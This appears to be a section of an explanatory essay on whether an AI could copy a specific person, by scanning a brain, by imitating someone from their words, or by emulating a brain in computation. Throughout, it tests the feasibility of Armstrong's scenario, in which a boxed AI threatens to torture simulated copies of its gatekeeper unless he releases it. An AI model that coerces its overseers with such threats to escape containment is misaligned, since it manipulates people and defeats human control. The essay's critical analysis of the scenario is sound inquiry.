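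## Where would a threatener get the information needed to copy a particular brain?

To run a copy of Dave, the AI needs a detailed enough description of his brain. Neither Elga nor Armstrong says where a threatener would get one.

### What there is to copy

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion for its synapses. The report gives 164 trillion as the most precise estimate, but that figure covers only the neocortex. A map of which neurons connect to which is called a connectome. A brain also has a molecular state, including the receptors and ion channels that determine how strongly a neuron responds to a signal. Nobody yet knows how much of this information a faithful copy would need.

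Storing a map of the brain's wiring would take about 0.9 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), according to a rough estimate that doesn't come from a published source. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits, and recording the approximate strength of a connection takes another 5, so each of the 164 trillion synapses needs 42 bits. Adding a byte for each of twenty proteins at every synapse would bring the total to about 4 petabytes, which a modest data centre could store.

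The images needed to extract the wiring are roughly a million times larger. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and to follow them researchers need an image in which each point represents a cube about 10 nanometres across. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that imaging a human brain at that resolution would produce 2 to 2.8 zettabytes of data, or more than two million petabytes. That is over a tenth of the world's estimated digital storage in 2025, although compression could shrink it about a hundredfold.

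### Slicing and swelling

To map a brain's wiring, researchers preserve its structure with chemicals, remove it, stain it with heavy metals and cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick. An electron microscope photographs each slice. Software then lines up the images, traces each neuron from slice to slice and marks the synapses, and people correct its mistakes. A fibre one millimetre long can run through 50,000 images, and an error in any of them can split a neuron in two or join it to its neighbour in the reconstruction.

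Expansion microscopy enlarges brain tissue so that a light microscope can pick out the synapses. Researchers embed a piece of brain in a gel that swells in water, stretching the tissue to 16 or more times its original width. They can also label particular proteins, which recovers some of the molecular detail missing from an electron microscope's grey images. Like slicing, this works only on dead tissue.

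The first complete connectome, published in 1986, was of a worm with about 300 neurons. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of a female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons. A June 2026 map joined the fly's brain to its nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord, and covered around 160,000 neurons, according to Business News This Week's *Researchers Publish First Complete Connectome of Fruit Fly Brain and ‘Spinal Cord’*. The first map of a male fly followed that September, with 166,700 neurons, according to WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*.

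IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* reports that, within days of the September publication, a developer had connected a simulation of the male fly's wiring to the video game DOOM. He fed the game's images to the simulated visual neurons and used the resulting activity to move and shoot. But the developers had chosen which cells would control which commands, and the map didn't include all the electrical and chemical properties of the fly's neurons. A connectome can leave out a great deal. The worm's wiring has been available for forty years, but there is still no faithful emulation of the worm, partly because nobody has recorded more than about half of its neurons at once.

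No one has completely mapped a mammal's brain. The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* reports that the team behind the male fly map hopes eventually to apply its techniques to animals such as mice. As of September 2025, the largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses detected by software, but people had checked only around 1,700 of its axons, the fibres that carry neurons' outgoing signals.

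The largest human sample, taken from a patient's temporal cortex during epilepsy surgery, is also about a cubic millimetre. That is roughly a millionth of a brain, and its images fill 1.4 petabytes. Software found about 16,000 cells in the sample, and experts had fully proofread 104 of them, spending more than three and a half hours on each. At that rate, proofreading a whole brain would take 300 billion hours. Google's tracing program PATHFINDER reportedly makes the work 84 times faster, which would still leave more than 3 billion hours.

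Imaging would also be slow. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that twenty of the fastest electron microscopes, running continuously, would need about four years to image a mouse brain. A human brain is 2,000 to 2,800 times larger, so imaging one in a year would take about 200,000 of these microscopes, at $0.5 million to $10 million each. In one demonstration of expansion microscopy, an ordinary light microscope imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in six and a half hours. At that rate, a human brain would take about 900,000 years, though faster microscopes would reduce this greatly.

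In his 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons estimates that a first human connectome would cost about $100 billion, and each later one tens of billions. He gets these figures by multiplying his estimates for a mouse by a thousand, and he assumes that software will soon do nearly all the proofreading. Recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron, and at that rate a human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion. He also guesses that a first working human emulation might arrive by the late 2040s for tens of billions of dollars, but warns that it could easily cost ten times as much and take 20 to 50 years longer.

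Even then, the first emulation would probably be of a generic human. Schons expects this because researchers can't get enough data from one brain and will have to combine data from many. The Philosophy Defense Force would need to go further and reproduce Dr. Evil in particular.

### Reading a living brain

The methods that work on living people are far too coarse. The nearest thing to a copy of a living person so far is a simulation of 86 billion neurons by researchers at Fudan University in China, who based its wiring on MRI scans of one of them. Each point in their images of brain structure represented a cube three millimetres wide, which contains almost two million neurons on average. The researchers could infer from the scans which regions were probably connected, but they had to guess at the connections between individual neurons.

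Finer methods can't reach most of the brain. Light scatters in tissue, so microscopes can show individual cells in a living mouse only to a depth of about 1.5 millimetres. Electrodes can record single neurons in people, but one of the best probes records about 100 at a time and damages tissue going in. X-rays pass through the whole head, but the dose needed to show synapses would harm the tissue. An MRI scanner detects a signal from the water in each small volume of brain, and the signal shrinks with the volume. A cube 10 nanometres wide would give a million-billionth of the signal from a cube one millimetre wide.

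A threatener would also have to get the data out of the brain, which is easier if it can be done slowly. Reading one petabyte from a living brain in a day would require a steady 93 gigabits per second, without overheating the brain. But a threatener might not be in a hurry, and over ten years the same petabyte needs only about 25 megabits per second, which an ordinary home internet connection can carry. Both rates assume that something inside the skull has already traced the wiring, since the raw images would require about a million times as much data.

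The physical obstacles are therefore more serious, but they apply only to known methods. Zanichelli and colleagues mention "neural dust", speculative tiny sensors scattered through the brain, as a possible exception to the limits on recording. Chemicals that make living tissue transparent might let microscopes image deeper tissue. A threatener who understood brains well enough might also infer much of the wiring from a partial record.

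If scanning is always fatal, Dave has an argument that neither Elga nor Armstrong considers. If he is the original, he is alive and so hasn't been scanned, and the AI is lying if it says that a copy made from a scan of his brain already exists. If he is such a copy, the original Dave is dead, and nothing the copy does will open the original's box.

The argument doesn't prove that Dave is the original, because someone could preserve his brain when he dies, scan it decades later and make a copy relive this afternoon. But the copy would also remember his life after this afternoon unless someone first removed those memories, and nobody knows how to remove chosen memories from a connectome. A scan of a dead brain also doesn't capture the activity it had when alive, so the threatener would have to wake the copy and lead it through the afternoon again, with the same room and the same words on the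 screen. A boxed AI that Dave can switch off would struggle to wait for him to die, but a government or a company might not.

### Rebuilding a gatekeeper from text

A common objection to Armstrong's story is that an AI couldn't learn enough to rebuild Dave just by exchanging text with him. Zanichelli and colleagues make a similar point about a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary doesn't mention, it would probably invent one. A diary contains far less information than its writer's brain, and many different brains could have produced the same diary.

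A rough calculation, again not from a published source, shows the size of the gap. If Dave writes 2,000 words a day for 60 years, he produces 44 million words, or about 260 million characters. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that printed English carries about one bit per letter, because a reader can often guess what comes next. Dave's writing therefore contains about 260 million bits, or 33 megabytes. The wiring estimate above was about 7 million billion bits, some 26 million times as much. If the AI also had a transcript of everything Dave ever said, at 16,000 words a day, the wiring estimate would still be about 3 million times larger.

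Armstrong's AI has much less than this. Its two conversations with Dave lasted 23 seconds in total, enough for about 60 words, or 350 bits. Picking out one person among eight billion takes only 33 bits, so the AI may well have worked out who Dave is. That could be useful if it had already read his emails, but describing Dave takes far more information than identifying him.

The comparison with the wiring makes the AI's task look harder than it is, because Dave's experience may not depend on most of those synapses. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 that an adult's long-term memory holds only about a billion bits. By that measure, a lifetime of writing is about a quarter the size of its author's memory. But Dave's writing can't supply a quarter of his memories, because much of it is repetition or is about the world in general, and little of it records things like what his mother's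 face looked like.

Knowledge of people in general could fill many of the gaps. All healthy human brains have the same regions and the same broad types of cell, so an AI that had studied other brains wouldn't need to learn these from Dave. His genome would provide more information, but it contains only about 750 megabytes, far too little to specify every synapse, so the remaining detail must come from experience and chance. The effects of chance may matter. Zanichelli and colleagues note that even genetically identical flies have lasting individual habits, such as a preference for turning left.

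The AI also needs to match Dave only while he is deciding, as he sits at a terminal reading words that the AI wrote. But he can use those minutes to test his memory, and the AI can't know what he will think of. Suppose he recalls twenty private details, and the AI has a one-in-ten chance of guessing each correctly. The chance that a copy gets them all right is then 1 in 10^20. By varying its guesses across a million copies, the AI could cover every combination of six details, but it would have to guess the other fourteen by chance. If it could guess each detail correctly nine times out of ten, however, about 120,000 of the million copies would match. Nobody has measured how predictable a person's private memories are to someone who knows a great deal about people and a little about that person.

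The AI may not need to guess correctly. If Dave can't rule out that memories like that of the green front door were invented, a copy with a complete and plausible past might be enough to worry him. The AI would then need very little information about Dave, but it would need to know how to build a convincing person. That would require writing an entire childhood into a simulated brain, which nobody knows how to do.

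The objection therefore works against Armstrong's AI if its copies are supposed to have Dave's actual memories. It is weaker against an AI that has years of Dave's messages and a working model of a human brain, and it fails if the AI can give its copies an invented past that they never question.

### Could the important detail be uncopyable?

All of this assumes that good enough instruments could, in principle, record whatever matters about a brain. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson questions that assumption in his 2013 essay *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*. Under the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, no process can turn one unknown quantum state into two identical ones. Measuring the state first doesn't help, because measurement generally disturbs it. Aaronson suggests that a person's choices might depend on such states, if chaotic processes in the brain amplify tiny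 events such as the opening of an ion channel. If so, nobody could make a copy accurate enough to predict the person without disturbing or destroying the original.

Aaronson offers this as a possibility and doesn't claim to have shown it. A computer program is easy to copy because its ones and zeros don't depend on the exact state of every electron in the machine. He asks whether the brain also has a level at which one could copy everything important and ignore the physics underneath.

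The standard view is that a copy probably wouldn't need to capture the brain's quantum states or the exact behaviour of every synapse. Heat and collisions in warm, wet tissue should destroy delicate quantum states long before a neuron can fire. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until their brains show no electrical activity, and the patients usually wake with their memories, which suggests that memories are stored in something more durable than ongoing electrical activity. Synapses are also so unreliable that a brain that depended on the exact behaviour of each one could hardly function.

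Aaronson can accept much of this, because his suggestion requires only that a microscopic event occasionally change a decision, and the experiments with single extra spikes show that the effects of small events in a brain can grow. But if the events are ordinary random noise, a simulation can generate its own. The copy might then decide differently from Dave, but it couldn't tell that its noise wasn't his. If Dave is afraid only for himself, Aaronson's suggestion would reassure him only if what he feels, as well as what he decides, depended on the states that can't be copied.

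## How well can a person be imitated from their words and behaviour?

A threatener who can't scan Dave's brain might still be able to build a behavioural model of him from his emails, old questionnaire answers or a recording of his job interview. The usual starting point is a language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. In the simplest method, prompting, the builder gives the model the material about Dave and tells it to answer as he would. If there is too much material, a search program picks out the passages that seem relevant. The other method, fine-tuning, trains the model further on Dave's own words or on other people's answers.

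### Answering a survey as someone else

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants then played economic games for real money and took a personality test and the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire. The researchers gave a language model each person's interview transcript and had it answer as that person.

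People don't always repeat their own answers, so the participants answered everything again two weeks later. Normalised accuracy is the rate at which the model matches a person's answers, divided by the rate at which the person repeats them. If a model matches 68 of Dave's 100 answers, and Dave repeats 80 of them, its normalised accuracy is 85%. The survey result in the first version of the paper, from November 2024, was also 85%.

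A 2026 revision uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The last column of the table divides its results by the participants' own consistency.

| Method of answering the survey | Answers matched | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The most common answer every time | 59.3% | 75% |
| Opus 5.5 with demographic facts only | 60.4% | 76% |
| Opus 5.5 with the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
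| Opus 5.5 with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Smaller model, fine-tuned, with the same material | 75.2% | 95% |
| The participants, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Always giving the most common answer scores 75% on the normalised measure without any knowledge of the person, which makes 85% look less impressive. The newer results are well above that baseline and are the strongest of 2026 for predicting individuals' survey answers. However, the fine-tuned model had an advantage because it had learned from other participants' answers to the same questions.

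The simulations did much worse on the games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations given both interviews and survey answers missed people's real choices by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have missed by 0.28, and the participants' own later choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. Dave's decision about the box is more like one of these games than a survey question, since he has to act and something is at stake.

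### Predicting people in general and predicting Dave

In 2025 Olivier Toubia and colleagues released *Twin-2K-500*, a dataset of over 2,000 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions. Digital twins, which were language models given some of a person's answers, predicted that person's other answers with 87% normalised accuracy. But the researchers didn't compare the twins with models given only a person's demographics.

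Peng, Gui and colleagues, including Toubia, made that comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025). They invited the same people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article. Accuracy meant how close a twin's answer came to the person's on the scale provided. The twins scored 74.8%, models given only demographics 74.6%, models told nothing about the person 73.4%, and random answers 62.9%. The difference between the full twins and the demographic models could have been due to chance.

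The researchers also measured whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did the same. The average correlation was 0.20, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relationship. Park and colleagues reported a much higher correlation in 2024, but they calculated it across questions for each person. A model can do well on that measure just by giving the answer most people would give to each question.

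Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, separated the two kinds of knowledge by splitting each answer into the average answer to the question and the person's deviation from it. In all four datasets they examined, predicting the average for everyone was more accurate than using the language model. When participants answered the same questions about four weeks apart, 61% of the variation in their deviations was stable, and nearly all of that stable variation was specific to the question. For instance, Dave might like jazz more than most people do and coriander less, and a general description of his personality would reveal neither. The language model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific variation. Newer models didn't help much, and the two fine-tuned models did worse than the originals.

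Better statistical methods might make digital twins more accurate. *SYN-DIGITS* (2026) reports that a method using people's answers to other questions raised the twins' correlation with new users by 18% to 176%.

These results seem to conflict with Park and colleagues' new figures, where the best simulations clearly beat guessing the most common answer. The likeliest explanation is that their material was often relevant to the questions. The interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave grounds for inferring about four in ten more. Ahn and colleagues found a similar pattern in one dataset, where the model captured a fair amount about which policies a person would support but almost nothing specific to the person on other questions. An AI predicting whether Dave will open the box should therefore look for times when he faced something similar, since years of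 his opinions on other subjects may add little.

### Talking like Dave

To answer a survey question, a model only has to choose from a handful of options. In conversation, Dave could say almost anything, and he might say something different if the same moment were repeated, so researchers rarely score a model on his exact words. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, suggests that a clone should match the range of things a person might say and how likely each is. By that standard, two Daves whose behaviour diverges because of noise in their brains could both be good copies.

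*Before You Say It* (Samaradivakara, Liang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a test of predicting someone's next sentence. Fourteen people wore a smartwatch that recorded their conversations for 7 to 10 days, over 1,000 hours in all. A language model looked for patterns in how each person spoke, such as deflecting challenges from an authority figure but not from a friend. It then predicted the purpose of the person's next remark, though not its wording. A second model scored the predictions from 0 to 1. They averaged 0.60 with the person's own patterns, 0.46 with no personal information, and 0.46 with somebody else's patterns. The improvement therefore came from knowing the particular person, though the study covered only everyday conversations.

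*HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could predict what particular people would write in news comments, book reviews, emails and other settings. The best model averaged only about 13 out of 100 for matching the content of the real replies. Plausible replies are easier to produce. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed strangers a user's past messages and two replies, one real and one from the paper's model. The strangers picked the model's reply 57% of the time for chats with AI assistants and 50% for Reddit comments.

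Friends are harder to fool than strangers. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used ten years of one volunteer's private messages to imitate his answers to 60 questions. Five strangers with a short profile of him ranked one model's answers above his own, but seven people who had known him for at least three years picked his real answers most often. In live chats in *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), participants mistook a fine-tuned model with a memory system for the real person 44% of the time, and the best prompted model 25% of the time.

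The best evidence on imitation in unusual conversations comes from a game that Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) devised in *Who are you?*. A player chats with a friend and an impersonator for up to ten minutes, then has to say which is the friend. They discuss how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, stop a runaway train or defuse a bomb in a museum. The researchers built an AI impersonator of the lead author from about 434,000 messages sent or received over ten years, a personality test and a short autobiography. His friends chose the AI over another friend impersonating him in 7 of 10 games, and chose him over the AI in 13 of 20. With so few games, either result could be due to chance.

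Passing this test is easier than it sounds. In the researchers' human-only games, players identified their friend in 17 of 30 games, which could also be chance. The rules also discouraged personal questions, because asking what someone gave you for your birthday, for example, would end the game at once. Even so, one friend recognised the author when he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party, while the AI saw the same exchange and missed the clue.

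The AI in this game was Gemini 1.5 Pro, already several generations old, and Guo and colleagues used a small model, so today's best models would probably do better. No published study appears to have tested whether a model can predict one person's exact next sentence in a conversation as strange as Dave's with the AI.

A threatener may not need the exact sentence, because Dave either opens the box or doesn't, and even a very crude program might predict which he will do. A model built from his words might do better, and the AI could use a correct prediction to impress him. But none of these experiments tested whether a model had anyone's memories or experiences. Brunet points out that a clone's success depends on who is judging it and for how long. In the experiments the judges were friends, strangers and other programs. A duplication threat needs a copy that can't tell *itself* from Dave,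 and a copy could fool his friends without meeting that requirement.

### Would a perfect imitator have to think like Dave?

Perhaps a model could imitate Dave well enough only by going through the same mental steps he does. If so, a threatener might end up with a real copy of him without scanning his brain. This version of the argument, including its arithmetic, doesn't come from a published source.

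Nobody could imitate Dave by storing all his replies in advance. The games with the AI averaged about 43 messages of eight words, or roughly 2,000 characters. If English carries about one bit per character, as Shannon estimated, there are around 10^600 plausible chats of that length, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. A perfect imitator would have to work out its replies as it went along. Since Dave's replies depend on his memories, moods and habits of thought, it would need something that shaped its replies in the same way.

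Some of the experiments support this. Wu and colleagues got their best results by training a model to write down what a user probably believed, wanted and felt before composing the reply. Models trained only to copy replies tended to pick up surface habits, such as using a lot of emojis, and miss the point. So it helps to represent what is going on in a person's mind. But representing a feeling doesn't require having it, just as a novelist can note that a character is furious with his brother and stay calm.

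Other results suggest that current models reach people's answers by different routes from the people themselves. Park and colleagues found that their simulations worked partly by finding answers in the transcript and partly by inference. When a participant mentioned being a student, for example, the model could infer that he probably had no supervisor at work, which the student knew without inferring it. The researchers also tried decision trees, a conventional statistical method that follows a series of simple rules. The trees don't reproduce people's thinking, but given people's demographics and other survey answers, they matched 72.6% of their answers, almost the same as Opus 5.5's 72.8%.

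The argument is strongest for a model that nobody could distinguish from Dave through any conversation, however long. Today's models are far from that. Even a perfect imitator would only have to reproduce what could affect its replies. If Dave has cold feet and a tune stuck in his head but mentions neither, the model can match every word he types without representing either. Its experience, if it had any, would then differ from his.

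Still, Dave can't be certain the argument is wrong. Suppose he thinks there is a 2% chance that the AI's model of him is good enough to have an experience matching his own. By Elga's rule, even a million runs of the model shouldn't raise his credence that he is one of them above about 2%, as with copies built from a single faulty record.

### People whose writing is in the training data

Some people who write a lot online have suggested, not entirely seriously, that they are probably simulated already. Language models have trained on their posts and can write in their voices on request. There may be several imitations of each writer, all of which would claim to be the real person.

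Elga's rule doesn't support this conclusion, because it counts only individuals whose experiences the writer couldn't tell from his own. A chatbot asked for a film review in a certain blogger's style draws on what he has published. It has no record of the room he is sitting in or the argument he had that morning. It might invent a room for the review, but it is very unlikely to match his room and everything else he can see and remember at that moment. Ten million such reviews would make no difference, because they would all lack these details.

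A looser standard, such as comparing oneself with everyone living on some version of 21st-century Earth, doesn't help much either. A few paragraphs of film criticism would count only if somebody was living a life while the model wrote them. The blogger would have more reason to worry about a model that had his private diary and medical records and spent hours imagining his day in detail. Even then, he would need some reason to think the model was experiencing that day and not just describing it.

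## How much computation does one copy take?

A chatbot that imitates Dave can run on about a dozen specialised chips. A simulation of his brain would need thousands, and perhaps more than exist, depending on how much biological detail it must include. Nobody knows how much detail is necessary, and estimates of the computing power required differ by a factor of up to a million billion.

Engineers measure computing power in FLOP/s, the number of FLOPs (additions, multiplications and similar operations) a computer performs each second. The Nvidia H100, an AI chip, is a convenient unit of hardware. It performs about 67 trillion ordinary operations a second and has 80 gigabytes of fast memory.

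### What the estimates measure

The best-known low figure comes from Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, on how powerful a computer would have to be to perform any mental task the brain can. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods of estimation. His central figure was about 10^15 FLOP/s, which is only 15 H100s. But this figure is for a machine that could match the brain's abilities, and so do Dave's job, without having anyone's memories. A copy of Dave would also have to remember his childhood.

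Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for brain emulation instead considered the computation needed to reproduce a brain's own workings. They estimated about 10^18 FLOP/s for a network of simple neurons that send each other spikes, and 10^25 or more for a simulation that included the brain's molecules. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), Sandberg followed a workshop of experts in assuming that the right level was probably in between, around the detailed electrical behaviour of neurons. He thought an emulation was unlikely ever to be feasible if it needed much more detail than the level of proteins. Computing power was the last requirement to be met in 56% of the futures his model generated, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%, though he warned that the model was largely built from his own guesses.

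Zanichelli and colleagues worked out two more specific cases. In the simpler one, each neuron is a single point that adds up incoming signals, slowly leaks charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold. In the other, each neuron has five connected compartments with their own ion channels, which capture some of the processing in the neuron's branches. Its synapses also grow briefly weaker or stronger with use. They note that a realistic model of a neuron might need hundreds of compartments.

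For a mouse, they give a range of 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron. Multiplying these figures by 86 billion gives the point-neuron row below and the less demanding of the two five-compartment rows, assuming a human neuron needs about as much computation and memory as a mouse's. All figures are for one brain running at normal speed.

| What the computer simulates | FLOP/s | Memory | What this leaves out |
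|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever matches the brain's abilities (2020) | About 10^15 | Not estimated | The particular person |
| Point neurons | About 3 × 10^16 | 1.3 petabytes | Branches of neurons, all changes at synapses, brain chemistry |
| Five-compartment neurons, updating a synapse only when a spike arrives | About 3 × 10^17 | 2.6 petabytes | Lasting changes at synapses, brain chemistry, non-neuronal cells |
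| Five-compartment neurons, updating every synapse at every step | 1.4 × 10^19 | 2.7 petabytes | The same |
| Spiking network (2008) | About 10^18 | At least 0.6 petabytes | Most of what happens inside a neuron |
| Molecular detail (2008) | 10^25 and above | Up to about 10^27 bytes | Individual atoms |

Neither of Zanichelli and colleagues' models can form new long-term memories. Such a copy might behave normally for seconds or minutes, but if Dave's copy took ten minutes to decide, it could forget how the conversation began. A copy that noticed the gap would have good reason to think it wasn't the original.

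### Counting the operations

The estimate of 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s for five-compartment neurons comes mostly from the synapses. A human brain has roughly 170 trillion of them. The simulation advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, so it updates each synapse 10,000 times a second. Each update takes about eight operations, because the program has to adjust three numbers: the current the synapse is producing, how much of its supply of transmitter is left, and how readily it releases more. The synapses therefore require

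170 trillion synapses × 10,000 updates per second × 8 operations per update = 1.36 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

The neurons add 3.45 million FLOP/s each, or 3 × 10^17 altogether, which is only about 2% of the total.

At their advertised speed, 100,000 H100s could together perform 10^20 operations a second, enough to run about seven such brains. But they reach that speed only when multiplying large, dense grids of numbers, as language models require. Each neuron in a brain connects to only a few thousand of the other 86 billion, so a grid of the brain's connections would be almost entirely zeros. At each chip's ordinary rate of 67 trillion operations a second, they could run about half a brain.

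Moving the data is even harder. If each synapse takes 16 bytes to describe, the chips have to read 27 billion gigabytes per second to update every synapse at every step. An H100 can read about 3,000 gigabytes per second, so this would take nine million of them, though clever programming could reduce that number.

Almost all of this work is unnecessary. Human neurons at rest typically fire between 0.5 and 4 times a second, so at any given step hardly any synapses are receiving a spike. An event-driven simulation ignores a synapse until a spike reaches it. It then calculates in one go how the synapse has changed since the previous spike, which is possible because the three numbers drift back towards their resting values along known curves. This takes about 100 operations instead of eight, but if neurons fire once a second on average, it happens once a second instead of 10,000 times:

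170 trillion synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 operations per spike = 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

That cuts the computation for the synapses by a factor of 800. The total falls by a factor of only about 44, to 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, because the program still has to update each neuron's continuously changing voltage at every step. About 4,800 H100s could do the arithmetic. A real program would save less, since the chips also have to send each other spikes. The total would double if every neuron fired 20 times a second, as some do during a task.

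### Why memory becomes the limit

The computer can skip the arithmetic for an idle synapse, but it still has to store the synapse's state. At 16 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses take up 2.7 petabytes, which would fill the memory of 34,000 H100s, seven times as many chips as the arithmetic requires.

Giving the copy long-term learning roughly doubles the memory, because each synapse must then keep a record of its recent activity. The total, about 5.4 petabytes, would fill all the fast memory of El Capitan, one of the world's most powerful supercomputers. An informal estimate from 2026, made partly with an AI's help, is 3 to 5 petabytes for the synapses and 10,000 to 40,000 H100s to run one copy at normal speed. These figures are rough, and the low end depends on deleting most of the brain's weakest synapses. Nobody has tested whether a person would survive that unchanged. Renting 20,000 H100s,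 the middle figure, at $2 an hour per chip would cost $40,000 for each hour the copy runs.

Faster processors won't necessarily help much, because memory has grown far less than speed. Zanichelli and colleagues find that El Capitan is 42,400 times faster than a leading supercomputer of 2004 but has only 540 times as much memory. Running the copy more slowly wouldn't help much either. Sandberg points out that an emulation running at a tenth of normal speed needs a tenth of the computing power but has just as many synapses to store. To benefit from the slower speed, the threatener would have to move the synapse data to cheaper, slower memory. The copy wouldn't notice the change, because its simulated surroundings would slow down along with its thoughts.

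Running a copy would also take a lot of electricity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 20,000 of them draw up to 14 megawatts, while Dave's brain runs on about 20 watts. In most of Sandberg's scenarios, the first emulations use far more energy than a living brain, and in some, more than the world's entire electricity production. The Allen Institute, a neuroscience research institute in Seattle, said in May 2026 that emulating a human brain would take something like a whole data centre.

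### The largest simulations so far

Several groups have run simulations with about as many neurons as a human brain, but none copied a particular person's brain. In 2021, Tadashi Yamazaki and colleagues simulated a human-sized cerebellum, the part of the brain that coordinates movement, with 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses. The simulation ran on 82,944 of the smaller computers, called nodes, that made up Japan's K supercomputer. The researchers tested it on a reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the scene moves, and its neurons fired at rates similar to those in animals. It ran 578 times slower than real time.

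The Fudan University simulation covered the whole brain and used MRI scans of one of the researchers. Its 2024 paper describes 86 billion point neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses running on 14,012 graphics chips. The simulation ran between 65 and 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired. At the slower speed, Armstrong's AI would need about ten hours to simulate a copy for the five minutes before the threat.

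After the researchers adjusted the simulation to match brain scans, its activity had a correlation of 0.75 with real activity across the cortex. It also predicted people's emotional ratings of pictures with a correlation of 0.66. These results don't show that a person can be copied, because the simulation's connections were guessed and couldn't have contained anyone's memories.

*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest run to date. It simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen, and compared activity in normal and epileptic versions of the model. The program sustained 24.4 million billion FLOP/s, about 1% of the nodes' theoretical peak. One reason is that messages between processors averaged 357 bytes, while the network works best with messages of several thousand. The simulation also needed the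 memory of at least 4,608 nodes, which have about 2.7 petabytes in total.

Feng and colleagues' neurons are simple points, and their synapses never change, so the simulated brain can't learn. The researchers drew the strengths and delays of its connections at random, within limits set by MRI data. Because the program had generated the connections from a random number formula, it could discard them to save memory and regenerate them whenever a neuron fired. In a smaller test, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of the original. A threatener would have to store Dave's connections, because they depend on his life and no such formula would regenerate them.

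More detailed simulations are much smaller. Dueweke, writing for the Allen Institute, describes a simulation of a mouse's whole cortex that includes the inner structure of each cell. It has almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. According to Feng and colleagues, it used 145,728 nodes of Japan's Fugaku supercomputer. A human brain has roughly 9,000 times as many neurons as the simulation.

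Event-driven hardware, which computes only when a spike arrives, may eventually close some of the gap. Intel's Hala Point, a machine of this kind, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses. Matching the human brain's synapse count would take about 1,300 such machines.

### Running faster than life

Armstrong's AI threatens each copy with a thousand subjective years of torture. Running one copy at normal speed would take a thousand years and occupy 20,000 H100s throughout, so the AI presumably intends to run its copies much faster.

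Adding chips helps only up to a point, because each step of the simulation depends on the brain's state in the step before, so the computer has to finish one step before it can start the next. If each step simulates 100 microseconds of brain activity, the computer has 100 microseconds to compute it at normal speed, 10 microseconds at ten times normal speed, and 1 microsecond at a hundred times.

With 20,000 H100s, each chip simulates about 4.3 million neurons. Even with less precise arithmetic, which doubles its speed, a chip needs about 11 microseconds per step just to update them. The copy therefore couldn't run at ten times normal speed, but it could run at about five, with some time left for the chips to communicate. Adding chips would leave each one fewer neurons to update, but messages between chips also take time. Feng and colleagues measured just over one microsecond for a single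 hop across LineShine's network, which would use up the entire step at a hundred times normal speed.

The limit isn't quite that strict, because spikes also take time to travel through a real brain. In Feng and colleagues' simulation, spikes took 76 steps on average to reach their destination, and the program used the delay to send messages while it calculated other things. But some spikes arrived after a single step, and those would have to stay on the same chip or travel between chips almost instantly. A machine designed around the brain's layout might therefore run faster than a cluster of H100s. Sandberg says the speed limit depends on how far the available hardware can divide up a brain's work.

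Simulating a thousand subjective years at five times normal speed would still take 200 years. At the rental price above, that would cost about $70 billion per copy, compared with $350 billion at normal speed. An AI would need very different hardware or a much simpler model of Dave to finish before anyone switched it off.

### The room around the copy

A simulated Dave also needs a simulated environment. Bostrom argued in his 2003 paper on the simulation argument that a simulator only has to compute enough to stop the people inside from noticing anything wrong. No conceivable computer could simulate the whole universe atom by atom, but the simulator can leave out the inside of the Earth, represent distant stars crudely, and fill in microscopic detail when somebody looks through a microscope. Bostrom estimated that the human senses take in at most about 10^8 bits per second, so supplying them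 takes almost no computation compared with simulating the brain.

A simulation of Armstrong's story needs very little scenery, because Dave sits in one room for a few minutes and reads text that the AI has written. A video game can draw a reasonably convincing office on a single graphics chip, while simulating the brain takes thousands. Dr. Evil's surroundings would take somewhat more computation, since he might look out at the moon or try the battlestation's instruments.

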